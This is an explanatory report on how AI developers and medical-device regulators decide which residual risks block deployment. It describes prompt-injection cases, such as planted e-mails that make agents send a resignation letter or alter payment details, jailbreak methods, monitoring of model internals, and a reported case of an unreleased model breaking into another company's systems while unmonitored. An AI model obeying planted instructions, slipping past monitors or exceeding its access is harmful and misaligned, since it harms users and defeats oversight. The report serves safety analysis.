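# Deciding which AI risks should block deployment and which can be managed

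## What a residual AI failure is and what can be done about it

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). Companies build chatbots, assistants and software agents on such models, and they usually know before release some of the ways these products will fail. Developers have made many of the known failures much rarer, but for most of them nobody has a method that brings the rate to zero. Someone must then decide whether to hold the product back until the failure is under better control or release it with limits and monitoring. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after all safeguards have been applied the residual risk. A residual failure is one that still happens sometimes with every safeguard switched on.

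Three cases show how different such failures can be.

Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads, which the system follows as if its user had written it. For example, an AI assistant might read its user's inbox, summarise it and send replies. An attacker e-mails the user instructions for the assistant, often invisible to a human reader, and the assistant carries them out. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a demonstration against the company's own browser agent. A planted message contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the message and sent the resignation. Criminals also use the technique. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) relays findings from the security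 firm Barracuda, including an invoice e-mail with hidden instructions for the summarising AI to add a fake priority task that changed a supplier's payment details.

A general-purpose model has enough biological knowledge to give some help to a person building a biological weapon, and its developer has trained it to refuse requests for such help. Some users get around the refusal with a jailbreak, an input that causes a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

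A medical assistant that answers questions about treatment occasionally states the wrong drug dose, even though nobody is attacking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still produced clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

### Why the rate does not reach zero

When ordinary software misbehaves, a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and correct them. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by writing queries that keep the command separate from the visitor's text, so the database never executes that text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models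 allow no such separation. The user's request to summarise the inbox and the stranger's message reach the model as one run of tokens. Training can make the model favour the request over the message, and marking the message as data helps somewhat, but neither guarantees that the model will ignore instructions in the message. He concluded that developers may never fully fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

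The point holds for learned behaviour in general. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the mathematical objectives that developers use in training capture only part of what they want, and the safety training they add afterwards does not carry over to every input. Researchers have got past refusals by asking in a language that was rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust quantitative assurance that a model will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

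Testing cannot cover every input, because the possible inputs have no practical limit. An agent that works in a browser may encounter planted instructions in e-mails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forum posts and any web page. A filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" leaves countless paraphrases unblocked. The medical assistant has the same problem even when nobody is attacking it, because no test set covers every combination of drug, age, weight, other illness and clumsy wording.

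Attackers also learn from their attempts, so a failure rate measured against last month's attacks can be out of date even if the product hasn't changed. OpenAI trained a model to attack the company's own agent. The attacking model drafts a prompt injection, runs it against a simulated copy of the agent, reads how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises the draft before committing to it. It found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning in this way, but they can still try, watch and try again, and OpenAI itself judges that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The wrong-dose rate should be steadier, as long as the model and the people asking stay the same.

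Work on safeguards is still worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has measured how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. For biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes and a publicly known technique to jailbreak the earlier system, but more than 7 hours and a newly invented attack to jailbreak the later one. However, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

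Newer figures show that some developers have made better use of what they know than others. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, where the attack worked in every domain tested, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000, if one exists at all. FAR.AI calls this result "not a certificate of safety", which is reasonable because the headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, while AISI used specialists.

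FAR.AI also argues against being too resigned to residual failures, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. A developer who says a failure cannot be eliminated may therefore be describing a risk that nobody knows how to remove, or one that it has left in place while competitors removed theirs. Both are residual risks in the strict sense, but only a developer with the first kind can defend itself by saying that perfection is impossible.

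### Hazard, harm, likelihood and severity

The vocabulary for discussing residual failures comes from product safety. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) takes its definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm.

Harm is the damage itself, which for the e-mail assistant might be the theft of a user's tax documents or a payment to a false supplier. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Here, the hazard is that the assistant reads text from strangers, can mistake that text for instructions, and can act in the user's name. The malicious message is the event that turns the hazard into harm.

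Likelihood is how often the harm occurs, and the figure means little without a unit, such as per message or per company per year. As an invented example, suppose a company has 10,000 employees who each receive five planted messages a year, and the assistant ignores 99% of them. It still obeys 500 of the 50,000 messages. If the assistant must ask before it sends anything, and employees catch nine in ten bad requests, 50 get through each year. A release decision needs the yearly total per company at least as much as the rate per message.

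Severity is how bad each case is. Those 50 cases may be 45 silly replies and five leaked contracts, or they may include one transfer large enough to bankrupt the firm. The residual risk is the 50 cases that remain after the training, the filters and the confirmation screen, together with the harm they do. It changes when a safeguard is added or when attackers double their output.

### Failures of the model and failures of the product

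The resignation letter had two causes. The model treated a stranger's text as an order, and only changes to the model or its input will make that error rarer. The product also let the model send mail while it was handling a stranger's text, and ordinary code can prevent that.

David C focuses mostly on the product. He recommends fixed rules outside the model that hold whatever the model outputs. He also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes information from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant reading a stranger's message should not be able to either. The model remains just as easy to fool, but fooling it does less damage. The product is also less useful, since much of the mail that people want help answering comes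 from outside.

The rule doesn't catch everything. An assistant that can only summarise can still lead an employee to make the transfer by putting the fake payment task at the top of the summary. Mascellino reports that Barracuda said no single control would stop every variation, and that it advised companies to strip hidden text before the AI reads it and to require human approval for payments and changes of supplier details. Human approval can also fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort.

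The product can matter even more in the biological-weapon example, because the same model can carry very different residual risks depending on how it is released. A developer that hosts its model can monitor requests and answers and ban accounts. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can run it without the monitoring and easily remove the trained refusals, as AISI notes. For the medical assistant, a lookup that compares each stated dose with a reference table would stop some errors that further training had failed to fix.

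### From refusal to acceptance

A gate is a rule or decision that stops a deployment until the developer meets a stated condition. A mitigation is a measure that makes a failure rarer or less harmful while the system runs. There are several options between blocking a deployment and releasing a system without restrictions.

| Answer | What it means | For the e-mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse release | The product does not go out, and no planned change would alter that | The company gives up on an assistant that acts on strangers' mail |
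| Delay release | The product waits for a stated condition | Launch waits until the assistant withstands an agreed set of attacks |
| Release to vetted users | A small, known group gets access first | Trained staff at a few client firms use it |
| Release with fewer permissions | Everyone gets a product that can do less | It reads and drafts, and a person presses "send" |
| Release with monitoring | The product does everything, and someone watches and can step in | The company logs each action and suspends accounts that behave oddly |
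| Release and accept | The developer adds no further restriction | A named manager records that the remaining risk is tolerable |

These options can be combined freely. For example, OpenAI released its browser agent, had it ask for confirmation before purchases and emails, advised users to keep it logged out of sites it did not need, and kept looking for attacks after launch. Staged release means starting with a small or vetted group and widening access as evidence comes in. Every option in the table except refusal and delay also involves some risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person or body to go ahead with a known residual risk. Vetting and monitoring reduce the risk that has to be accepted but never eliminate it.

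Each safeguard works better for some failures than for others. Removing the "send" button prevents much of the harm the e-mail assistant could do. It does almost nothing in the biological-weapon case, because the text of the answer is itself dangerous. Checking who is asking makes more sense there.

A mitigation is often what allows a blocked deployment to go ahead. FAR.AI mentions a leading developer that held back a model until it could deploy stronger biological and cyber safeguards. A deployment gate can also block one permission without delaying the rest of the product. For example, the e-mail assistant could ship today with its summarising feature while the sending feature waits.

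Developers can also loosen or tighten restrictions after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a loop: assess the risk, mitigate it if it is too high, assess it again, and if it is still too high, halt the deployment or recall a model already on the market. In established safety engineering, this loop continues after launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) makes this point against AI developers who concentrate their safety arguments on the moment of deployment.

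Choosing between these responses to a residual failure requires knowing more than how often it happens. A medical assistant that errs once in 10,000 answers has the same failure rate as a model that yields to one jailbreak attempt in 10,000, but an attacker can make 10,000 attempts and needs only one to work. The choice also lacks a settled outside check, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established mechanism for validating the risks that AI developers accept before a release.

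Three existing practices offer methods for deciding which risks to accept. AI developers publish safety policies that name in advance the levels of model ability, called capability thresholds, at which they will require stronger safeguards or a halt. Medical device regulators ask whether a device's expected benefits outweigh the risks that remain after its maker has reduced them. Security officers let a system with known weaknesses run if a senior person, called the authorizing official, accepts the risk and takes responsibility for it.

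## How AI developers' safety policies decide on a release

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Each policy covers a short list of dangerous abilities. The companies wrote them voluntarily, but lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI.

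Each company has had to decide what triggers closer scrutiny of a model, what its staff must then show, who makes the decision, and what happens if the case is too weak. The companies revise these rules often. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been at version 3.4 since July 2026, and that is still the latest version listed on the policy's web page, last updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has been at version 2 since April 2025, but the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise it.

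### Anthropic: a periodic report and a judgment by two officers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) names four ways AI models might contribute to a catastrophe. They might help people with a basic technical education make known chemical or biological weapons. They might do the work of the few world-class specialists who could develop new ones. A model that a company or government relies on heavily might sabotage that organization's work, raising the odds of a later disaster. Finally, models might automate research, especially AI research, so thoroughly that progress outpaces everyone's ability to respond. Anthropic calls each of these a threat model and attaches a capability threshold to it.

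Most of the scrutiny of Anthropic's models happens on a schedule. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly available models, plus any internal ones that it judges significantly riskier than those it has already covered. It doesn't have to publish a Risk Report before each launch, but if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks at release. For a riskier model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

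For each threat model, the report must state the "remaining absolute risk", Anthropic's term for residual risk. Anthropic therefore can't report only how much its models add to the danger from other developers' models. It must also say whether it believes it has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards meet the standard it recommends for that threshold. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and why, in what it calls a risk-benefit determination.

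Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, bases its section on misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

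Anthropic must also disclose where its practice departed from what the previous report described. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the August document revealed an 11-month gap in which the company's bioweapon filters did not run on exchanges with contractors. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result. The public learned of the gap because the company had committed to disclosing such departures, but the gap also shows that a documented safeguard can be missing from one channel for months.

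Anthropic's specialists draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the board. The board and the Trust must approve the report only if its argument relies heavily on the risk that rivals' models already pose. Anthropic must bring in outside reviewers if the Trust asks for a review, or if a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and omits information a reader would need to judge the risk. The reviewers publish their criticisms but have no veto.

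A weak case has no fixed consequence, except in two situations that depend on what competitors are doing. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate mitigations in place in time, but it dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. It can still pause whenever it sees fit. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic did so on 30 November 2026, stopping the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development.

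### OpenAI: two thresholds and an advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a model's capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier to follow, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm. It needs safeguards during development too, because even before release someone could steal it, or it could cause damage while staff train and test it.

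OpenAI staff first write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do. If the model reaches a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well those held up in testing. The Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and advises the company's leadership (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

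OpenAI tightens controls before it has proof that a model has crossed a capability threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it tightened controls on that basis. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the threshold and that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which is the standard for release (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

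To meet that standard, OpenAI had to deal with both the risk that a malicious user would get the model to attack a well-protected system and the risk that the model would do so unprompted. The second risk exists even if no customer ever uses the model, and it accounts for much of the extra work that a Critical rating brings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the controls in the company's own research environment. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

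When the case for deployment fails, OpenAI's written rules are stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI will not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards are sufficient. For models rated Critical, it wrote in 2025 that it would halt further development until it had specified which safeguards would be adequate. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival has already released a comparable model without meeting them.

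OpenAI has since decided that its framework no longer covers enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the framework dated from December 2023, and that an unreleased model had broken into another company's systems during testing while OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes part of the replacement, which has separate safeguards for research, use by staff and external release.

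### Google DeepMind: a safety case for each critical level

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no measures against it. To set these levels, the company maps the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the minimum ability a model would need to make each one possible. In version 3.0, from September 2025, these routes included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs, and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 also has tracked capability levels, which accompany the critical ones.

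The developer's testers set an alert threshold below the critical level, with enough room that a model should trip the alert before it becomes dangerous and before the next round of tests is due. An alert leads to a closer assessment.

Once a model reaches a critical level, staff build safeguards and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The company releases the model externally only after the appropriate internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could automate AI research.

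The framework contains written acceptance criteria, so staff know in advance what the safety case has to establish. In version 3.0, the criterion for misuse is essentially whether the safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. If they have not, the team must strengthen the safeguards and make the case again. Google DeepMind ties the argument more closely to the release of a particular model than Anthropic does. It also puts more weight than OpenAI on a single connected argument and less on a committee's reading of two reports, though in practice the contents probably overlap a good deal.

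### The biological-weapon model under each policy

Suppose a company hosts a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen. The model refuses such requests, and filters catch most of those it fails to refuse. Specialists still find a universal jailbreak after seven hours, about as long as AISI's experts took to find one in the stronger of the two systems AISI compared. The company fixes that jailbreak and assumes that others exist.

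| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers scrutiny | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Meaningful help to novices in making known biological or chemical threats (High) | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| What staff must show | Protections at least as strong as the current ones, and benefits that justify the remaining risk | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | A safety case that the risk is acceptable |
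| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate, on the advisory group's advice | A governance body within the company |
| If the case fails | The two officers choose what to do | No deployment | No external release |

All three companies would probably release this model. None of them requires that jailbreaks be impossible. Anthropic recommends that safeguards be hard to circumvent "reliably" and "sustainably", and this model's safeguards arguably meet that standard, because a jailbreak takes specialists seven hours and stops working within days. All three companies would also want filters, monitoring and a way to ban accounts, so a customer might not notice any difference between the three products.

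The outcomes could diverge if the company could not fix the jailbreak but hospitals and vaccine laboratories badly wanted the model. Anthropic would explicitly weigh the model's value to them in its risk-benefit determination. OpenAI's release standard mentions only the risk, so a team that wanted to release the model would have to argue that the safeguards are sufficient despite the unfixed jailbreak, and the Safety Advisory Group could reasonably disagree. But people impressed by the benefits may also accept weaker safeguards as sufficient, in which case both companies would make the same decision and justify it differently.

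The policies can also differ on whether a model's capabilities need examining at all. For example, a model might help a novice make a small amount of a known nerve agent, enough to kill dozens of people. OpenAI could rate this capability High because its threshold refers to known chemical threats. The same model might fall below Anthropic's threshold, which requires a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

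Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies differ most on new weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's second weapons threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates could use it in place of one of the few hundred people in the world with the necessary expertise. The weapon would have to be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. At that point Anthropic plans to extend its current protections to more kinds of request and to brief policymakers on the most worrying routes to harm. OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, and it requires safeguards for Critical models during development. A partly trained model with this ability could therefore halt work at OpenAI, while Anthropic's policy would let training continue and require the company to analyse and report the risk.

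In none of the three does anyone outside the company have to agree before a launch.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

A threshold can block a release only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. For biological weapons, nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to give the model to a thousand novices and count how many produce a pathogen. Developers instead use tests such as exam questions on laboratory work, or trials in which volunteers attempt harmless steps with and without the model's help. Strong results make it more plausible that the model has the dangerous ability, but they don't show whether a real attacker could complete every stage.

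Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even harder to assess. The company considers it met if models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons plausibly related to automation. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Someone then has to compare the current pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and decide how much of the difference is due to automation rather than more staff and chips.

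Anthropic has rewritten this definition more than once. In July 2026 it decided that steady progress would not count if AI tools were only making up for what would otherwise be a sharp slowdown. It conceded in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In a February note on an earlier version of the threshold, Anthropic (2026) had already written that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

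Outside experts with good access can reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a private version of the August Risk Report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, which is the most important thing to know about a threshold meant to give early warning.

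OpenAI's rule for Astra is probably the best available response to this problem. Poor measurement leads to more caution if a company must act once it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, but to less if it acts only when the ability has been proved. Anthropic took the cautious side in the 2024 version of its safety policy, which required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The drawback is false alarms, and a developer that has many of them will be tempted to redefine the threshold.

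### "Significantly", "sufficiently", "appropriate"

Even with a perfect measurement, the final decision depends on how a few words in each policy are interpreted. Anthropic recommends a strong argument that users will not become "significantly" more likely to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At Google DeepMind, the "appropriate" body decides whether the risk is "acceptable".

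A hypothetical calculation shows how much room for interpretation such a word leaves. Suppose that 1,000 people try to make a biological weapon each year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. That averages 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one every ten years. A company then releases a model whose safeguards keep 990 of these people from getting its help, but the other ten get help that raises their chance to 1 in 1,000. The average rises to 0.109 successful attacks a year.

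Anthropic could truthfully report either that its model makes an attack 9% more likely or that anyone who gets past the safeguards becomes ten times as likely to succeed. If an attack kills 10,000 people, the same figures imply 90 additional expected deaths a year. Some readers will call the 9% increase insignificant and others will call the 90 deaths intolerable, and Anthropic has not said which measure "significantly" refers to or how large it may be. The company acknowledges in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the arguments.

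OpenAI has attracted the same criticism. A commentary on the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, meaning how confident the company must be that they work, and the commentator concluded that the framework was therefore not much of a commitment. This seems right as a reading of the text. OpenAI can report, as it did for Astra, that its newest model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the previous one. Nobody outside the company can say whether 91.5% is a pass, because there was no published pass mark. (The refusals are also only one layer of several, so a pass mark for them alone would not mean much.)

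### How the policies score against other industries

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) is the most detailed outside assessment. It grades the published frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on established risk management principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the whole process.

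The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Nearly all the companies lacked three things: a quantitative risk tolerance (such as a maximum yearly probability of a given harm), specified capability thresholds at which they would pause development, and a systematic way to look for risks that nobody had thought of yet.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for every criterion, the best practice in any of the twelve frameworks. Such a company would score 52%, so even the best performer could have gained 17 percentage points by copying its competitors, without any scientific advance. The remaining 48 points require practices that none of the twelve had written down.

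These figures may be out of date because the assessment predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Anthropic's rewrite would not necessarily raise its score, since it added regular reports and outside review but removed the promise to pause.

The developers have a reasonable defence on several points. The assessment grades documents, and a company may be more careful than its document (or less, as the missing bioweapon filters show). A numerical risk tolerance is also little use without a way to measure the risk. An airline regulator can set a maximum accident rate because it has decades of flights to count. A developer that promised to keep the chance of a mass-casualty attack below one in a million per year could not reliably check whether it had done so. OpenAI makes a related point in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026.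 It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and thinks it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour nobody has seen before.

Detailed rules can backfire too. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. The company later reported that this led its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly, and that it had once finished three days late because staff were improving the tests. It then made two changes that each look sensible on their own: it extended the interval to six months, and it dropped a required safety margin that it had no reliable way to calculate.

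The defence is more convincing for the missing numbers than for the missing pause thresholds, because a company can say in words what would make it pause. OpenAI has partly done so for Critical models. Each time Anthropic or OpenAI replaced a fixed requirement with a judgment, the judgment went to executives of the company that wants to release the model. They may well judge honestly, but outsiders now have less to check their decisions against.

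### Failures too small for these policies

These policies apply only to very large harms. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The e-mail assistant would do far less harm than this. In the earlier example, it still obeyed 50 malicious messages a year at a company with 10,000 employees. If each message cost the company $10,000 on average, the yearly loss would be $500,000. For losses to reach even $100 billion a year, 200,000 companies of that size would have to use the assistant, with two billion employees between them. OpenAI also reserves its tracked categories for harm that is sudden or irreparable, which excludes losses that build up slowly through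 many small frauds.

Such failures go to ordinary product review instead. Security engineers, lawyers and product managers decide what the assistant may do, and the company's terms of use set out what customers may do with it. Anthropic acknowledges this division and points to its usage policy and its research on social effects for the risks its safety policy leaves out. A good argument for the division is that a board that had to consider every wrong dose and misdirected e-mail would have little attention left for pandemics. The drawback is that the companies publish no comparable thresholds or approval procedure for the failures users are most likely to meet.

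A company can also change whether it treats a risk as grounds for blocking a release or as something to manage afterward. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it removed the risk that its models might manipulate people on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations after release. Later that year, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation to its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI included an entry for harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that deals with the company's legal duties.

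As models improve, prompt injection could go from a problem for the product team to one covered by OpenAI's framework. A hijacked assistant that can only send mail does limited damage. But if the same attack works on an agent with Astra's hacking skills, the person who planted the text is in effect a malicious user of a Critical model.

The wrong drug dose is unlikely to make that move because it harms one patient at a time. No version of these three policies would stop a release because of it, but in countries where the medical assistant counts as a medical device, the developer must satisfy a regulator.

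## How medical device regulators accept or refuse residual risk

Whether a regulator examines the medical assistant depends on what its maker sells it for. US law treats AI as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention of disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). A company that sells an assistant to help people with diabetes set their insulin dose must therefore satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A general chatbot may give the same answer, but commercial chatbots are currently outside the FDA's remit, according to MedTech Dive.

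Device makers decide which residual risks to accept by following ISO 14971, an international standard whose current edition dates from 2019. Regulators in the United States and Europe recognise it. It sets out the steps and their order more explicitly than the AI developers' policies do, but it also lets the maker decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The steps of ISO 14971

The maker writes down what the device is for and how people could foreseeably misuse it, then lists the hazards. For an assistant that recommends insulin doses, one hazard is recommending too high a dose. The standard separates a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which somebody is exposed to the hazard. An excessive dose on a screen that nobody reads is only a hazard, but it becomes a hazardous situation when a patient is about to inject it. Harm occurs if the patient injects it and their blood sugar falls so low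 that they lose consciousness.

Next the maker estimates the risk, often by multiplying the probability of the hazardous situation by the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose the assistant recommends a million doses a year, and 1 in 2,000 is dangerously high and reaches a patient. That makes 500 hazardous situations. If one in ten ends in a serious episode of low blood sugar, the assistant harms 50 patients a year.

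For much software, nobody can estimate these probabilities reliably. ISO 14971 then requires makers to list the possible consequences and base their decisions on those. IEC 62304, the companion standard for medical software, requires makers to assume that the software will fail when they classify how dangerous it could be. This is a useful precedent for AI developers who can't measure a failure rate, because it lets them start work on safeguards without one.

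The maker compares its estimate with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance. If the risk is too high, it must look for controls in a fixed order of preference:

1. Make the design itself safe.
2. Add protective measures to the device or to the way it is manufactured.
3. Give users safety information, such as warnings, and train them where appropriate.

In the invented example, a safer design would have ordinary code calculate the dose from the doctor's rules, while the language model only recorded the patient's blood sugar readings. Dangerous doses would then come only from misrecorded readings. If that happened 100 times a year, the assistant would harm ten patients. A protective measure, such as a limit on how far the dose can change at once, might make 80 of those cases harmless and leave two patients harmed.

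Suppose the maker had instead kept the original design and told patients to check every dose with their doctor. If one in five did so, the number of patients harmed would fall from 50 to 40.

Warnings come last because they work only if the patient reads, understands and acts on them every time, whereas a dose limit works even if the patient has stopped checking. A patient who has received 200 correct doses has little reason to check the next one. The experiment described earlier, in which people corrected an AI less often when correction took effort, suggests that many patients would not check.

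After adding controls, the maker evaluates the residual risk and checks whether the controls have created new risks. For example, an insulin-dosing app that locks whenever a patient reports a new symptom prevents some overdoses but may leave the patient on too little insulin until a doctor responds.

If a residual risk still fails the maker's criteria and further controls aren't practicable, the maker may do a benefit-risk analysis. Suppose the criterion was at most one serious harm per million doses and two remain. The maker can then gather evidence on whether the device's benefits outweigh those two harms, perhaps because better blood sugar control keeps 30 of the same patients out of hospital. If the evidence doesn't show that they do, the maker has to change the device or narrow its intended use, for instance by excluding patients prone to low blood sugar. Otherwise the risk stays unacceptable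 and the device can't go ahead.

The maker then judges the overall residual risk, because 20 risks that each harm one patient a year may each be acceptable alone but together harm 20 patients a year. Once the device is in production and in use, the maker collects complaints, incident reports and new research, and reopens the analysis if a new hazard appears or an estimate turns out to be wrong.

### The European duty to keep reducing risk

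Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer can stop adding controls once the risk meets the criteria the manufacturer has set. The standard allows several policies for setting those criteria, including reducing risk as low as is "reasonably practicable", which leaves room to consider cost.

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation is stricter. Makers must reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. They must follow the same order of controls and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks their work.

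Suppose the assistant could prevent one of the two remaining injuries by reading each blood sugar value back to the patient for confirmation. Under ISO 14971 alone, a maker whose criterion permits two injuries could leave this feature out. In the EU, the expense of building the feature would be a weak justification for omitting it, and the maker would have to add it unless it made the device worse overall, for example because patients found it so tedious that they stopped recording their readings.

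Under a duty like this, the AI developers that FAR.AI criticised could not use their own thresholds to justify leaving a weakness that competitors had already fixed.

### The three American routes

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk, and most devices that need its permission reach the market by one of three routes.

| Route | Which devices | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The device is substantially equivalent to the older one, called the predicate |
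| De Novo | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate | Standard controls, usually with special ones for the new type, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical studies, gives reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective |

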